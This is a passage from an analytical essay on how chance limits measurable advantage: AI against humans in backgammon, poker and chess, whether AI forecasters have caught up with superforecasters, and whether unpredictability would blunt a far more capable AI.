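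*Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (Free Range Statistics, 2016) notes that a program's error rate is zero whenever it grades itself. Its true rate must be somewhat higher, but treating it as zero gives an upper limit on its advantage. The makers of eXtreme Gammon, the program most serious players use for analysis, equate an error rate of 0 with a backgammon rating of 2,240, a rate of 2.5 with 2,162 and a rate of 30 with 1,167. The server's formula converts these ratings into the perfect player's chances of winning.

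| Length of match | Against a top human (2.5) | Against a weak beginner (30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 52% | 77% |
| 7 points | 56% | 96% |
| 25 points | 61% | 99.8% |
| 150 points | 75% | over 99.99% |

A perfect backgammon player would lose about four of every ten 25-point matches against one of the best human players in the world. The dice are only part of the reason, since a beginner facing the same dice has almost no chance in a match that long. The best human players are also close to perfect. They have eliminated more than nine-tenths of the errors a weak beginner makes, a comparison largely free of luck. The perfect player's lead of 78 rating points in 25-point matches is less than half of one step on the complexity scale, compared with headroom of nearly five steps in chess.

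The Ultimate Backgammon Championship scores accuracy as well as results. Each seven-point match is worth one point to the winner and one to the player with the lower error rate. Even so, Hideaki Ueda lost the 2020 final to Mochizuki 14–10 with an average error rate of 2.61, still among the lowest on the list.

Luck decides even more at a lower level if the opponents are well matched. Free Range Statistics analysed about 650 of its author's online matches. Knowing who made the smaller errors predicted the winner 65% of the time, and knowing who had the better dice did so 97.9% of the time. Using both raised this to 99.7%, which is unsurprising because luck and errors together add up to the result.

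He also imagined a server where only expert programs played. Their ratings would all stay near the starting value of 1,500, and the differences between them would be almost entirely due to chance. The same programs had ratings of about 2,100 on a server full of people.

### Poker and Stratego

Poker programs overtook professionals soon after Claudico's defeat in 2015. In January 2017 Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed at Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four professionals over 20 days. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The organisers reduced luck by dealing the same cards twice with the sides reversed. A program with no advantage would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of winning by so much.

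If the noise was the same throughout, this result implies that Libratus would have been ahead of a professional about 54% of the time after 100 hands, 63% after 1,000 and 85% after 10,000. Without the reversed deals, its chances would have been closer to even. In Potter van Loon and colleagues' data, the best 1% of online players led the worst 1% more often than those percentages after the same numbers of hands. The formats differ, but Libratus, which beat four professionals by an enormous margin, may still have had a smaller advantage over them, relative to the noise, than good amateurs have over bad ones.

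Pluribus, from the same researchers, extended this to six-player tables in 2019. In its main test, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. After adjustment for luck, it won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands with a standard error of 2.5. A program with no advantage would have done at least as well about 3% of the time. This is much weaker evidence than there was for Libratus, even though the adjustment had removed most of the noise. Kim and Sandholm reanalysed these hands in 2026.

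Libratus aimed for a strategy that no opponent could beat on average, even one who knew it perfectly. In a two-player game, such a strategy makes money only when the opponent makes mistakes. Professionals now study with programs that calculate similar strategies, so a program's margin over them ought to shrink even if it plays as well as before.

Stratego has no cards or dice, but each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, so a sensible attack can run into a stronger piece by bad luck. Programs took longer to surpass people at this game. In 2022, DeepMind's DeepNash reached the level of strong human experts, but it was not clearly as good as the very best players. By late 2025, another program, Ataraxos, played far better than any human, and its training cost only a few thousand dollars.

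The limit on a program's visible advantage therefore depends on the game, and so does the remedy. In a session of poker, the main limit is chance, which playing more hands overcomes. In ordinary chess against people, a program already scores close to 100%, so a handicap helps to show how much stronger it is. Between chess programs, draws hide differences in skill, and unbalanced starting positions can help reveal them. Go scoring usually includes a half-point that prevents draws, so a stronger program can keep beating a weaker one until both are very near perfect play. In backgammon, longer matches would reveal the small gap between programs and the best people, but nothing could make that gap large.

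### Grading moves that nobody understands

Most of these comparisons use one program to judge another player, because people can't reliably grade play far above their own. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, considers how someone in 1970 might have evaluated a chess program by having grandmasters grade its moves. For decades, those grades would have matched the programs' real strength. By the late 1990s the method would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred no longer always won. A grandmaster who loses to a program can't necessarily tell whether it is slightly better or vastly better.

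Leela's odds games are an extreme case. Some of its moves look like mistakes to people and to ordinary chess programs, but they win games. Anyone who graded the moves without seeing the results would have underrated Leela.

A program can judge stronger play than a human can, but it still can't measure play much better than its own. The University at Buffalo notes describe an attempt to estimate the rating of perfect play by measuring how players' accuracy improves with their ratings, then extending the trend. If perfection means always choosing the program's top move, the trend puts its rating above 5,000, though even the strongest programs choose the same move only about 75% of the time. If it means making no errors according to the program's evaluations, a trend fitted to games from late 2024 puts the rating at 3,193, well below those of existing programs. To get through so many games,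 the grading program ran at a level of only about 3,100 to 3,200, which limited the estimate.

Backgammon's error rates have the same weakness. The program would count a move better than its own as an error, unless a slower, more thorough analysis showed that the program was wrong. This hardly matters while people make most of the errors, but it would if a program were grading a stronger one.

Competition solves the problem in games, because the players can play each other and the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the moves. Manheim points out that many other activities have no such contest. If an AI found a cancer that no doctor could see on a scan, a test based on doctors' judgments would count the finding as an error. Someone would discover the test's mistake only by checking what had happened to the patient a year later.

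## Whether human forecasters are near the limit of prediction

Grading a forecast takes no expertise, because the event eventually either happens or doesn't. People and programs can therefore compete at forecasting on fairly equal terms. The results show who was more accurate, but not how accurate anyone could have been.

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people are already close to the limit in many fields. They regard chess as an exception, because computers win at it largely through speed, which matters much less in most other work. In other fields, such as forecasting and persuasion, they often expect a high irreducible error, which is the error that even the best possible forecaster would make. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting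 geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

### Two kinds of forecasting error

Let q be the probability that the best possible forecaster would give an event, using all the available information, and let f be the forecast that somebody actually makes. Averaged over many events, that person's expected Brier score is

average of q(1 − q) + average of (f − q)²

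The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the penalty for differing from the best possible forecast. For the forecaster described earlier, who said 60% when the true chance was 50%, the two terms are 0.25 and 0.01.

New information can also lower the first term, the irreducible error. Suppose a researcher finds a way to split those 50% events into two equal groups, one whose events really have an 80% chance and one whose events have a 20% chance. The irreducible error then falls from 0.25 to 0.16. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore be right only if trained people already make good use of what they know and a better forecaster could learn little more in time to use it.

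### Markets against simple models

A study of American football, baseball and films gives their claim some support. In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) measured how much prediction markets improve on very simple forecasts. A prediction market typically sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Anyone with a more accurate estimate can profit by trading, which should push the price towards the best available forecast.

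For football, the researchers built a model from three numbers. Home teams win 58% of NFL games, and the model adjusts this figure by half the difference between the two teams' shares of wins over their last 16 games. A home team that had won 12 of its last 16 would have an 83% chance against visitors who had won 4. The model ignores everything else, including injuries and weather. Yet its typical error in predicting winning margins was 13.7 points, only about 3% more than the betting market's 13.3. Using home advantage alone gave an error of 14.5. In nearly 20,000 baseball games, a similar model and the market had the same error to two decimal places.

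For films, the model used the number of screens showing a film and the number of web searches for it in the week before it opened. The Hollywood Stock Exchange, a market that uses play money, predicted the opening-weekend takings of 97 films 6% more accurately than the model did. The researchers measured errors in logarithms because takings range from hundreds of thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions. The typical error was 0.65 for the market, or a factor of 1.9, and 0.69 for the model, or a factor of 2.0.

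These percentages don't show how much more predictable film takings were than football winning margins. Compared with making the same forecast every time, the football model accounts for 11% of the variance in winning margins and the market for 16%. For films, the model accounts for 87% of the variance in takings and the market for 88%. The film model needed only two facts about each film, but one of them, the number of screens, already reflects a forecast, because cinemas choose it partly by guessing how many people will come.

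The narrow gap between markets and models is also weak evidence of a limit, since both may have missed the same information. Good calibration doesn't show that forecasters are near the limit either. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, 60% of the events to which they give a 60% chance happen. Goel and colleagues point out that it rains or snows in New York on about 121 days a year, so someone who forecast a 33% chance every day would be perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who looked at the sky could still do much better.

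### Reeves and Alexander

Daniel Reeves, one of the researchers, returned to these findings in July 2026 in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather, where a simple rule captures most of the possible accuracy and further effort adds very little. He expects AI to become slightly better than the best human forecasters over the next couple of years, but allows that a true superintelligence might be different.

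Reeves thinks that AI will become vastly superhuman at most things, with forecasting as the exception, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view gives that place to chess. He would find an AI that stalled near the human level at forecasting no more reassuring than one that couldn't beat people at Candy Land, a children's game that involves no skill.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. He put the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. His main objection is that sport is a poor guide to anything else, because leagues work hard to keep results uncertain, for example through salary caps and drafts. He also points out that the football market's 0.4-point gain over the model is half the 0.8 points the model gained from knowing which teams were playing.

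Goel and colleagues had foreseen the objection about even matches and repeated the football test using only games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing one. In those games, the markets' typical error was 13.0 or 13.2 points, compared with 13.5 for the model, so their advantage stayed small. Alexander didn't find this convincing, because forecasts of world events are far more accurate than forecasts of sport. The football market's Brier score was 0.04 better than always guessing 50%. The professional forecasters at Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, beat that benchmark by 0.13, about three times as much.

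Part of that improvement requires no insight. In one recent Metaculus tournament, two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no", so always saying 33% would have scored 0.22. In football, always giving the home team 58% scores 0.24. If we measure from these scores instead, the improvements shrink to about 0.10 in the tournament and 0.03 in football, so the first is still about three times the second.

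Alexander's comparison shows that the limit Reeves found in sport doesn't apply to world events, but it doesn't rule out that the professionals already predict those events as well as anyone can. Some distant questions are also harder to predict than he suggests. He argues that a genius who really understood AI and economics could say almost for certain whether AI will take most jobs by 2050, but the answer also depends on laws, wars and elections over more than two decades.

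### How much better could a forecaster be?

To put numbers on the possible gain, Alexander used a scale on which Metaculus's professionals score about 35, the best AI forecasters about 30 and a perfect forecaster 100. He made three guesses at the highest score AI could reach, each of which assumes that AI will improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before:

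- If AI gains as much as the 2010 markets gained over simple models, its score will peak at 56.
- If it gains as much as Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, has gained over ordinary professionals, its score will peak at 65.
- If top forecasters are as far from perfection as top chess players are, its score will peak at 85.

For the chess comparison, he assumed the best players are about three pawns short of perfect play. That roughly fits Leela's classical match against Joel Benjamin, which the program narrowly lost when it started without a knight. Leela's blitz results would suggest a larger gap.

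Alexander then imagined a prediction market with a price of 50% for an event that will in fact happen. On average, the three hypothetical AIs would give the event 54%, 56% and 62%. These averages understate the improvement, because a good forecaster would also have to lower the odds of events that don't happen. A well-calibrated AI could average 54% on the events that happen by giving half of all questions priced at 50% a chance of 64% and the other half 36%. Of the events that happened, 64% would come from the first group, so the average would be 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or 54%. The table gives the equivalent forecasts for each guess.

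| Basis of the guess | Average forecast for events that happen | Equivalent forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price alone | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Simple model to market | 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.23 |
| Professionals to Samotsvety | 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.22 |
| Best chess players to perfect play | 62% | 74% or 26% | 0.19 |

Even the lowest guess would matter for decisions, since a 64% chance often calls for a different choice from a 36% chance. But the guesses are very rough. Alexander says he did some of the conversions on a napkin, with a lot of help from AI. He also assumes that AI will outdo the best people by a typical amount, when Reeves's central argument is that the next step will be much smaller.

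### Hurricanes

Reeves's comparison with the weather is worth taking literally. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny errors in measuring today's conditions grow until they make the forecast unreliable. A forecast for a particular day next month is therefore hardly better than the seasonal average. A hurricane's path over the next five days is subject to the same chaos, but AI has still made forecasts of it considerably more accurate.

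The meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that Google DeepMind's model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Up to 6 September, it was better by up to 30% when predicting five days ahead. It predicted the strength of storms about as well as the official forecasts did.

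Part of one season is a small sample, but 30% is ten times the football market's advantage over a simple model. This suggests that the five-day forecasts by the centre's experts, who had computer models to help them, were well short of the limit. Chaos means there is a limit, but researchers still have to find out how close current forecasts are to it.

Reeves could fairly reply that he chose next month's weather, not this week's. Nobody has measured whether a typical geopolitical forecast is more like predicting a storm's path five days ahead or the weather a month ahead. AI may also gain less in politics than in meteorology, because hurricanes obey known physics and forecasters have decades of detailed records of them, while each war or election differs from earlier ones in ways that are hard to measure.

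### Level with the superforecasters

By mid-2026, AI had caught up, or nearly caught up, with very good human forecasters. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have forecast far more accurately than most participants in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. A computer generates the rest from regularly published data, such as share prices and economic statistics.

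On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute tested whether each system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are above 0.05, the level below which researchers usually call a difference real. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which no AI had done before.

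A test with too few questions can also produce a high p-value, so a high p-value does not prove that two forecasters are equal. The institute acknowledged that its margins of error were wide and that the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the ones the AI systems answered. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

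*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the use of this old human baseline. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that they do better in teams. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that they had many questions and very little time. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. ForecastBench didn't measure the best a well-organised human team could do, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams.

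The comparison may also be unfair in the other direction, because human forecasters have had access to much better AI tools since 2024. A human team that uses them is not a purely human benchmark.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by giving bots and people the same new questions. Every season it compares the combined forecasts of the ten best bots with those of ten professionals, without letting the bots see what the professionals have said. On each question, the bots score

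100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities refer to the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 50%, the bots score +18. The table shows their average score per question.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
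| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

In the spring of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. A year later the difference was about 1%. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals still did better on 64% of the questions that season, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. In the summer of 2026, the average difference was 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart by luck about 94% of the time. The last margin of error in the table is calculated from that p-value.

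The best individual people were still ahead of the best individual bots. In the summer, professionals took the top four places on a combined leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than a team of the best ten.

These tournaments couldn't reliably detect the kind of advantage Alexander has in mind. On questions to which the professionals give a 50% chance, his three guesses would be worth about 4, 6 and 13 points per question. An advantage of 4 points is about as large as the spring tournament's margin of error and smaller than the summer's. The bots could therefore already be slightly ahead of the professionals, or still slightly behind.

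### Adding something to the market price

A system can forecast well just by copying a good prediction market. ForecastBench gives participants the market price for each market question, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted exactly the market price.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested how many forecasters had improved on the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Without the correction, some would pass by luck, as some mutual funds do. Only two entries passed without it: Cassi's system, which beat the market's Brier score by 0.022 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters, who beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017).

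Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are fair for the superforecasters and Cassi, because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the organisers chose before seeing any results. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute had drawn attention to Cassi's system for doing so well on market questions, and Dominus's test probably included many of the same ones. Cassi may well have found something that the market missed, but new questions would be a better test.

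Most of the models scored worse than they would have by repeating the price. ForecastBench's baseline models, which lack the research tools of the leading systems, score 51.5 on an index where always forecasting 50% earns 50. When they can see the price, they score 68.1, but copying it would earn 70.9. The superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi's system scores 76.6. These last two scores come from different sets of questions, and the index adjusts for difficulty.

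Across 57 questions, the superforecasters had a better Brier score than the market (0.083 against 0.100), so the market price wasn't the best possible forecast. But some of these "prices" are weak benchmarks, such as those from Metaculus, which are averages of forecasts that nobody has bet money on.

American interest rates are a harder test, because professional investors bet heavily on them. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports that the Financial Times found superforecasters 30% more accurate than the futures markets at predicting the Federal Reserve's decisions in 2024 and 2025. The Federal Reserve makes only about eight scheduled decisions a year, so luck could explain some of this advantage. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a later test by the same newspaper, in which an AI system did no better than the market. The AI's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market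 prices. If the superforecasters' advantage is real, people can predict these decisions better than the AI did.

### What betting profits show

One founder of a forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Another said his was beating the stock market by 25%, with investments chosen so that their value didn't depend on whether the overall market rose or fell.

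The Kalshi profit is about 57,000 times the original stake. If many people start with $35 and make only fair bets, their average wealth will stay at $35, so no more than one in 57,000 of them can end up with $2 million. A very large crowd of gamblers might contain one such winner, but Alexander heard this story at a conference from a person who builds forecasting systems, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

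The profit shows that many of Kalshi's prices were wrong and that an AI could find the errors. It doesn't show that the AI forecast better than the best people. Someone who knows that a contract selling for 50 cents has a 64% chance of paying $1 makes an average return of 28% on each purchase, and skilled people have made money this way for years. As Astral Codex Ten explains, people need hours to find and study each opportunity, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

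This also explains how AI can make money on prediction markets while most systems on ForecastBench do worse than the market price. A system on ForecastBench is supposed to forecast nearly every question, but a bettor can bet on only the few contracts that look badly priced.

Profits are also a poor measure of how much better forecasters could become. Alexander asked the founder whether he could multiply his money by the same amount again, to more than $100 billion. The founder said no, because his AI had already made most of the easy profits and similar systems were now competing for the rest. His returns would fall even if his AI kept improving, much as a good fund manager's alpha shrinks when the fund grows. Prices might eventually become so accurate that nobody could profit from them, but that would show only that the market had become as accurate as the best bots.

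### A ceiling or a crossing point

We would expect people and AI to score equally if both had reached the limit of prediction, but also if AI were improving steadily and happened to be passing the human level in 2026. We can't tell which is true from a single comparison, however precise.

We can't yet tell them apart from the trend either. According to Alexander, bots have been improving by about 0.9 Metaculus points a month. At that rate, they should have gained 3 to 4 points on the professionals between the spring and summer seasons, if the professionals stayed the same. They gained 1 point, give or take about 7, so they may have stopped improving or improved faster than before.

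If the bots beat the professionals by 5 or 10 points per question over several seasons, on new questions and without copying anyone, the professionals of 2026 were not close to the limit of prediction. A lead of 1 point would be consistent with Reeves's "slightly superhuman", but it would be harder to say whether it refuted Narayanan and Kapoor, who didn't specify how large a lead would be meaningful. They note that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as poor calibration.

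A continued tie would be harder to interpret, because the professionals could be improving at the same rate as the bots. Pooling four seasons would reduce the margin of error to between 2 and 3 points. If the average gap was still near zero, Alexander's guesses of 4, 6 and 13 points would then look too high. But those guesses would imply smaller gaps on questions where the answer is already fairly clear, so a firm conclusion might take longer. Alexander expects a decisive answer within two years, which is plausible if the bots pull ahead.

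Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that top human forecasters already use AI for research and analysis. If the professionals adopt every improvement in AI, bots may never pull far ahead of them, even as both become much more accurate. ForecastBench's old baseline is useful here because the superforecasters of 2024 can't have benefited from the AI systems of 2026. Comparing AI with them can show whether it has gone beyond what people could do with the tools of that time, while a live tournament can show whether it still needs human help.

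De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, and he doubts they are near their own limit, because some of their faults should be easy to fix. For example, bots often can't read web pages that any person can. Bots can also draw on more information than people can. In half an hour, a bot can do research that would take de Neufville a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Such documents are public, but a human forecaster would seldom have time to find and read them.

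Another way to look for headroom is to see how much the bots and the professionals disagree. If one gives a forecast of f and the other a forecast of g, the Brier score of their average is always better than the average of their two scores, by exactly

(f − g)² / 4

Two forecasters can't both be at the limit of prediction if they regularly disagree about the same events, because averaging their forecasts would beat at least one of them. In the spring tournament, the two teams' probabilities for the outcome that occurred typically differed by about a fifth, such as 50% and 60%. Averaging those two forecasts would improve on their average Brier score by only 0.0025. This agreement may mean that both teams were near the limit, or that they had read the same news and overlooked the same things.

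Better evidence for a ceiling would come from forecasters with different information and methods. If bots, human teams and markets all arrived at the same probabilities, and more time and documents made no difference, there would be little room to improve their forecasts. The superforecasters' results on interest rates suggest that forecasting had not reached that point by 2025.

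## Whether noise would blunt a much more capable AI

Being unable to predict what will happen doesn't always stop a competitor from winning, because a competitor, unlike a forecaster, can try to change it. For example, a sailor who can't predict next week's wind can still reach port by adjusting the sails.

Some writers on advanced AI think a much more capable AI would keep most of its advantage, because chance affects its opponents too. Others think that much of what people care about is so unpredictable, or depends so heavily on one lucky break, that even an enormous lead in ability would help the AI little.

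### Why the advantage might last

The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that uncertainty grows the further ahead one looks, until extra computing power stops helping. Sotala accepts in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are close to them. The birth canal limits the size of the human brain, which also uses a lot of energy and sends signals slowly. It would be a strange coincidence if these constraints had stopped human intelligence exactly where more of it would be useless.

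The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* disputes the argument that unpredictability would keep a superintelligence from planning much better than people do. That argument is roughly that plans require prediction, and chaotic systems are both common and unpredictable. The same reasoning would imply that people can't plan much better than other animals, yet people have come to dominate every other large animal without being able to forecast the weather a month ahead.

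The paradox of skill also supports this side, because it applies to competitors whose skills become more alike. In the earlier game, where luck had a standard deviation of 5, a skill gap of 3 gave the better player a 66% chance of winning. A gap of 15 would give her a 98% chance with the same amount of luck.

### Why it might be worth little

That calculation assumes that a gap of 15 is possible. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes two kinds of task that leave little room to outperform people. Some, like noughts and crosses, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, and others are so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. In either case, a huge difference in ability produces only a small difference in results, and luck's share stays high.

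Heninger (2023) uses pinball to show that predicting slightly further ahead requires far more precise measurement. Each time the ball hits a disk on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. On these figures, someone who knew the ball's position to the nearest millimetre could predict about two bounces, and measuring it ten million times more precisely would add only ten more.

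Long-term plans may have a similar problem. According to AI Impacts, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman claim that extra skill helps more with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is still possible, than with long-term ones, where even the best people rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. This is weak evidence, since voters and company boards may choose leaders for other qualities. A better test would be whether smarter chief executives run their companies better.

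The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* adds that many real-world problems have no vastly more efficient solution for a cleverer mind to find. It also argues that an ordinary person can often beat a superintelligence with luck or a small advantage at the start. Leela's handicap matches support this, though they suggest that the advantage sometimes has to be large.

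Both sides can be right about the same contest. Suppose a coin toss decides 80% of games and skill decides the rest. A perfect player would be the favourite against any weaker opponent but would win only 60% of the time. How much that advantage matters depends on how many games they play and what happens after a loss.

### Many contests, one contest or a chain

If the perfect player plays 100 of these games and the results add up, she will finish ahead about 97% of the time. In trading, insurance and advertising, a small advantage in each transaction often becomes a dependable profit in the same way, provided that luck is mostly independent between transactions and early losses don't bankrupt the player. If she instead stakes everything on every game, her chance of surviving ten games is 0.6%.

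In a single game, her chance of winning stays at 60% however weak her opponent is. The sceptics' case is strongest here, but even ten percentage points can be worth a lot. For a company bidding for a contract that would bring in $1 billion in profit, raising the chance of success from 50% to 60% is worth $100 million on average.

If a plan has 25 steps that must all succeed, and each has a 98% chance of success, the chance that the whole plan succeeds is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%.

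| Chance of success at each step | Chance that all 25 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7% |
| 95% | 28% |
| 98% | 60% |
| 99% | 78% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

The table partly supports both sides. Even someone who rarely makes a mistake will often fail to complete a long plan. If half of the 2% failure rate per step comes from events nobody could foresee or prevent, no amount of ability raises the chance of completing the plan above 78%. But long plans also magnify small differences in reliability. Someone who succeeds at 98% of steps is hard to tell apart from someone who succeeds at 95% if each attempts only one, yet the first is more than twice as likely to complete the plan.

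The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently. If one mistaken assumption would ruin several steps at once, failures cluster and the plan succeeds more than 60% of the time. In the extreme case, where the steps either all succeed or all fail, the plan's chance of success is 98%.

### What the abler side can change

So far, the competitors have had to accept the contest as they found it. In practice, a more capable competitor can often change it.

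Learning to recover from failure may be the most valuable change. Suppose someone notices each failed step in time to try it once more, with the same 98% chance of success. Each step then fails only 0.04% of the time, and the plan succeeds 99% of the time. Someone with only a 95% chance on each attempt, who can also retry each failed step once, completes the plan 94% of the time, much more often than a more reliable competitor who gets only one attempt at each step.

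Some failures don't allow a second attempt. If half of them don't, the 98% competitor's chance of completing the plan is about 77%. Repeating a step also helps less if the cause of the failure is still present.

Sotala relies on this kind of flexibility. He thinks that surely no planner, however intelligent, could make a single plan that allows for every contingency, but an AI could still notice changes and respond to them faster than its opponents. Expert players of most games can't work out a winning strategy from the first move, but they beat novices by responding better as the game develops. Speed of learning matters too. Sotala notes that versions of the Go program AlphaGo trained for perhaps a year in total, while the champion it beat, Lee Sedol, had been a professional since 1995.

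A more capable competitor can also choose when to compete. Suppose her chance of winning is 80% in favourable conditions and 40% in unfavourable ones, and both are equally common. She wins 60% of the time if she can't tell them apart, but 80% if she can and is free to wait for favourable ones. The benefit disappears if the contest has a fixed date, or if her opponent can also recognise the conditions and refuses to compete when they favour her.

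Pinball players choose their conditions in a similar way. In the comments on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a reader pointed out that experts try to keep the ball where they can control it and avoid the more chaotic parts of the table. The reader added that people deal with weather partly by forecasting it and partly by coping with whatever comes. Neither avoiding chaos nor coping with it requires predicting 12 bounces. A competitor can use these strategies only if part of the situation is controllable, though, and an opponent may try to push her out of that part.

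A skilled competitor can also choose how much risk to take. A favourite usually benefits from a quiet game, but an AI that started with far fewer resources than its opponents might prefer a complicated one, as the chess engine Leela does when it gives up a piece. A competitor that can tolerate a failure can also try several plans at once. If two independent plans each have a 60% chance of success, there is an 84% chance that at least one succeeds.

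### The price of foresight

A more capable competitor may also be able to learn to predict some of what others treat as noise. How much this helps depends on how much of the uncertainty nobody could remove, how much somebody could remove, and how much data, expertise and computing that would take. These factors can vary independently. A fair lottery has no pattern to learn. Archaeologists still have plenty to discover, but establishing a single fact about the distant past can take an enormous amount of expert work. Extra intelligence should help most where much remains to be learnt, people find it too difficult to learn, and the benefits are large compared with the effort and resources required.

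Lower research costs can give an AI an advantage even if the limit on forecast accuracy stays the same. Suppose anyone who studies an event for long enough can raise the accuracy of their forecast from 50% to 64%. A £100 bet at even odds then earns an average of £28. The research isn't worth doing for a person if it costs them £50, but an AI that can do it for £1 makes an average profit of £27 from information that was available to everyone.

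Sotala cites a forecasting tournament as evidence that foresight can take fairly little effort. Superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Since at least some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many different questions, Sotala infers that they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others. Pinball is very different, because tripling the number of bounces one can foresee requires astronomically more precise measurements.

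However, 300 days is a short time in politics. Sotala also cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who considered long-term political forecasting impossible. They imagined a 20th century in which Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been conceived as girls. History would have taken another course, but nobody can say which one.

Sotala answers that how predictable a field is depends partly on who is predicting. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork and intuition until meteorologists developed better theories. Computers have used people's Facebook "likes" to profile their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. In both cases people had overlooked useful information, but this doesn't show how much is left to find.

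The consequences of a surprising event may be easier to foresee than the event itself. Superforecasters probably couldn't have predicted the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they might well have predicted whether the United States would then threaten the Taliban with military action. A competitor who understands the consequences first can gain from an event that nobody predicted.

### When people have AI too

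Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI's opponent in these comparisons should be a person who also uses AI. People have always used tools to increase their abilities, and in this sense modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors, despite having much the same brains. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI.

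*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* develops the point by explaining that the irreducible error in forecasting can change. Better opinion polls would lower it, and AI could help researchers find better methods. Advances in AI can therefore improve both sides of the comparison. The guide claims only that a well-trained team with simple tools can achieve nearly all of the accuracy available at any given time.

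The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that this makes the claim true by definition. If "people with AI" is the unit, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in people. A person who accepted everything the AI suggested would score the same as the AI.

She offers chess as a warning. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team, and argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computers. By her account, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. She also objects to the idea that speed explains most of AI's superiority, because in some fields AI has passed what turned out to be only a human limit. Human methods of predicting protein structure had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before the program AlphaFold reached about 90%, and AI has produced new proofs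 for problems that mathematicians had worked on for years.

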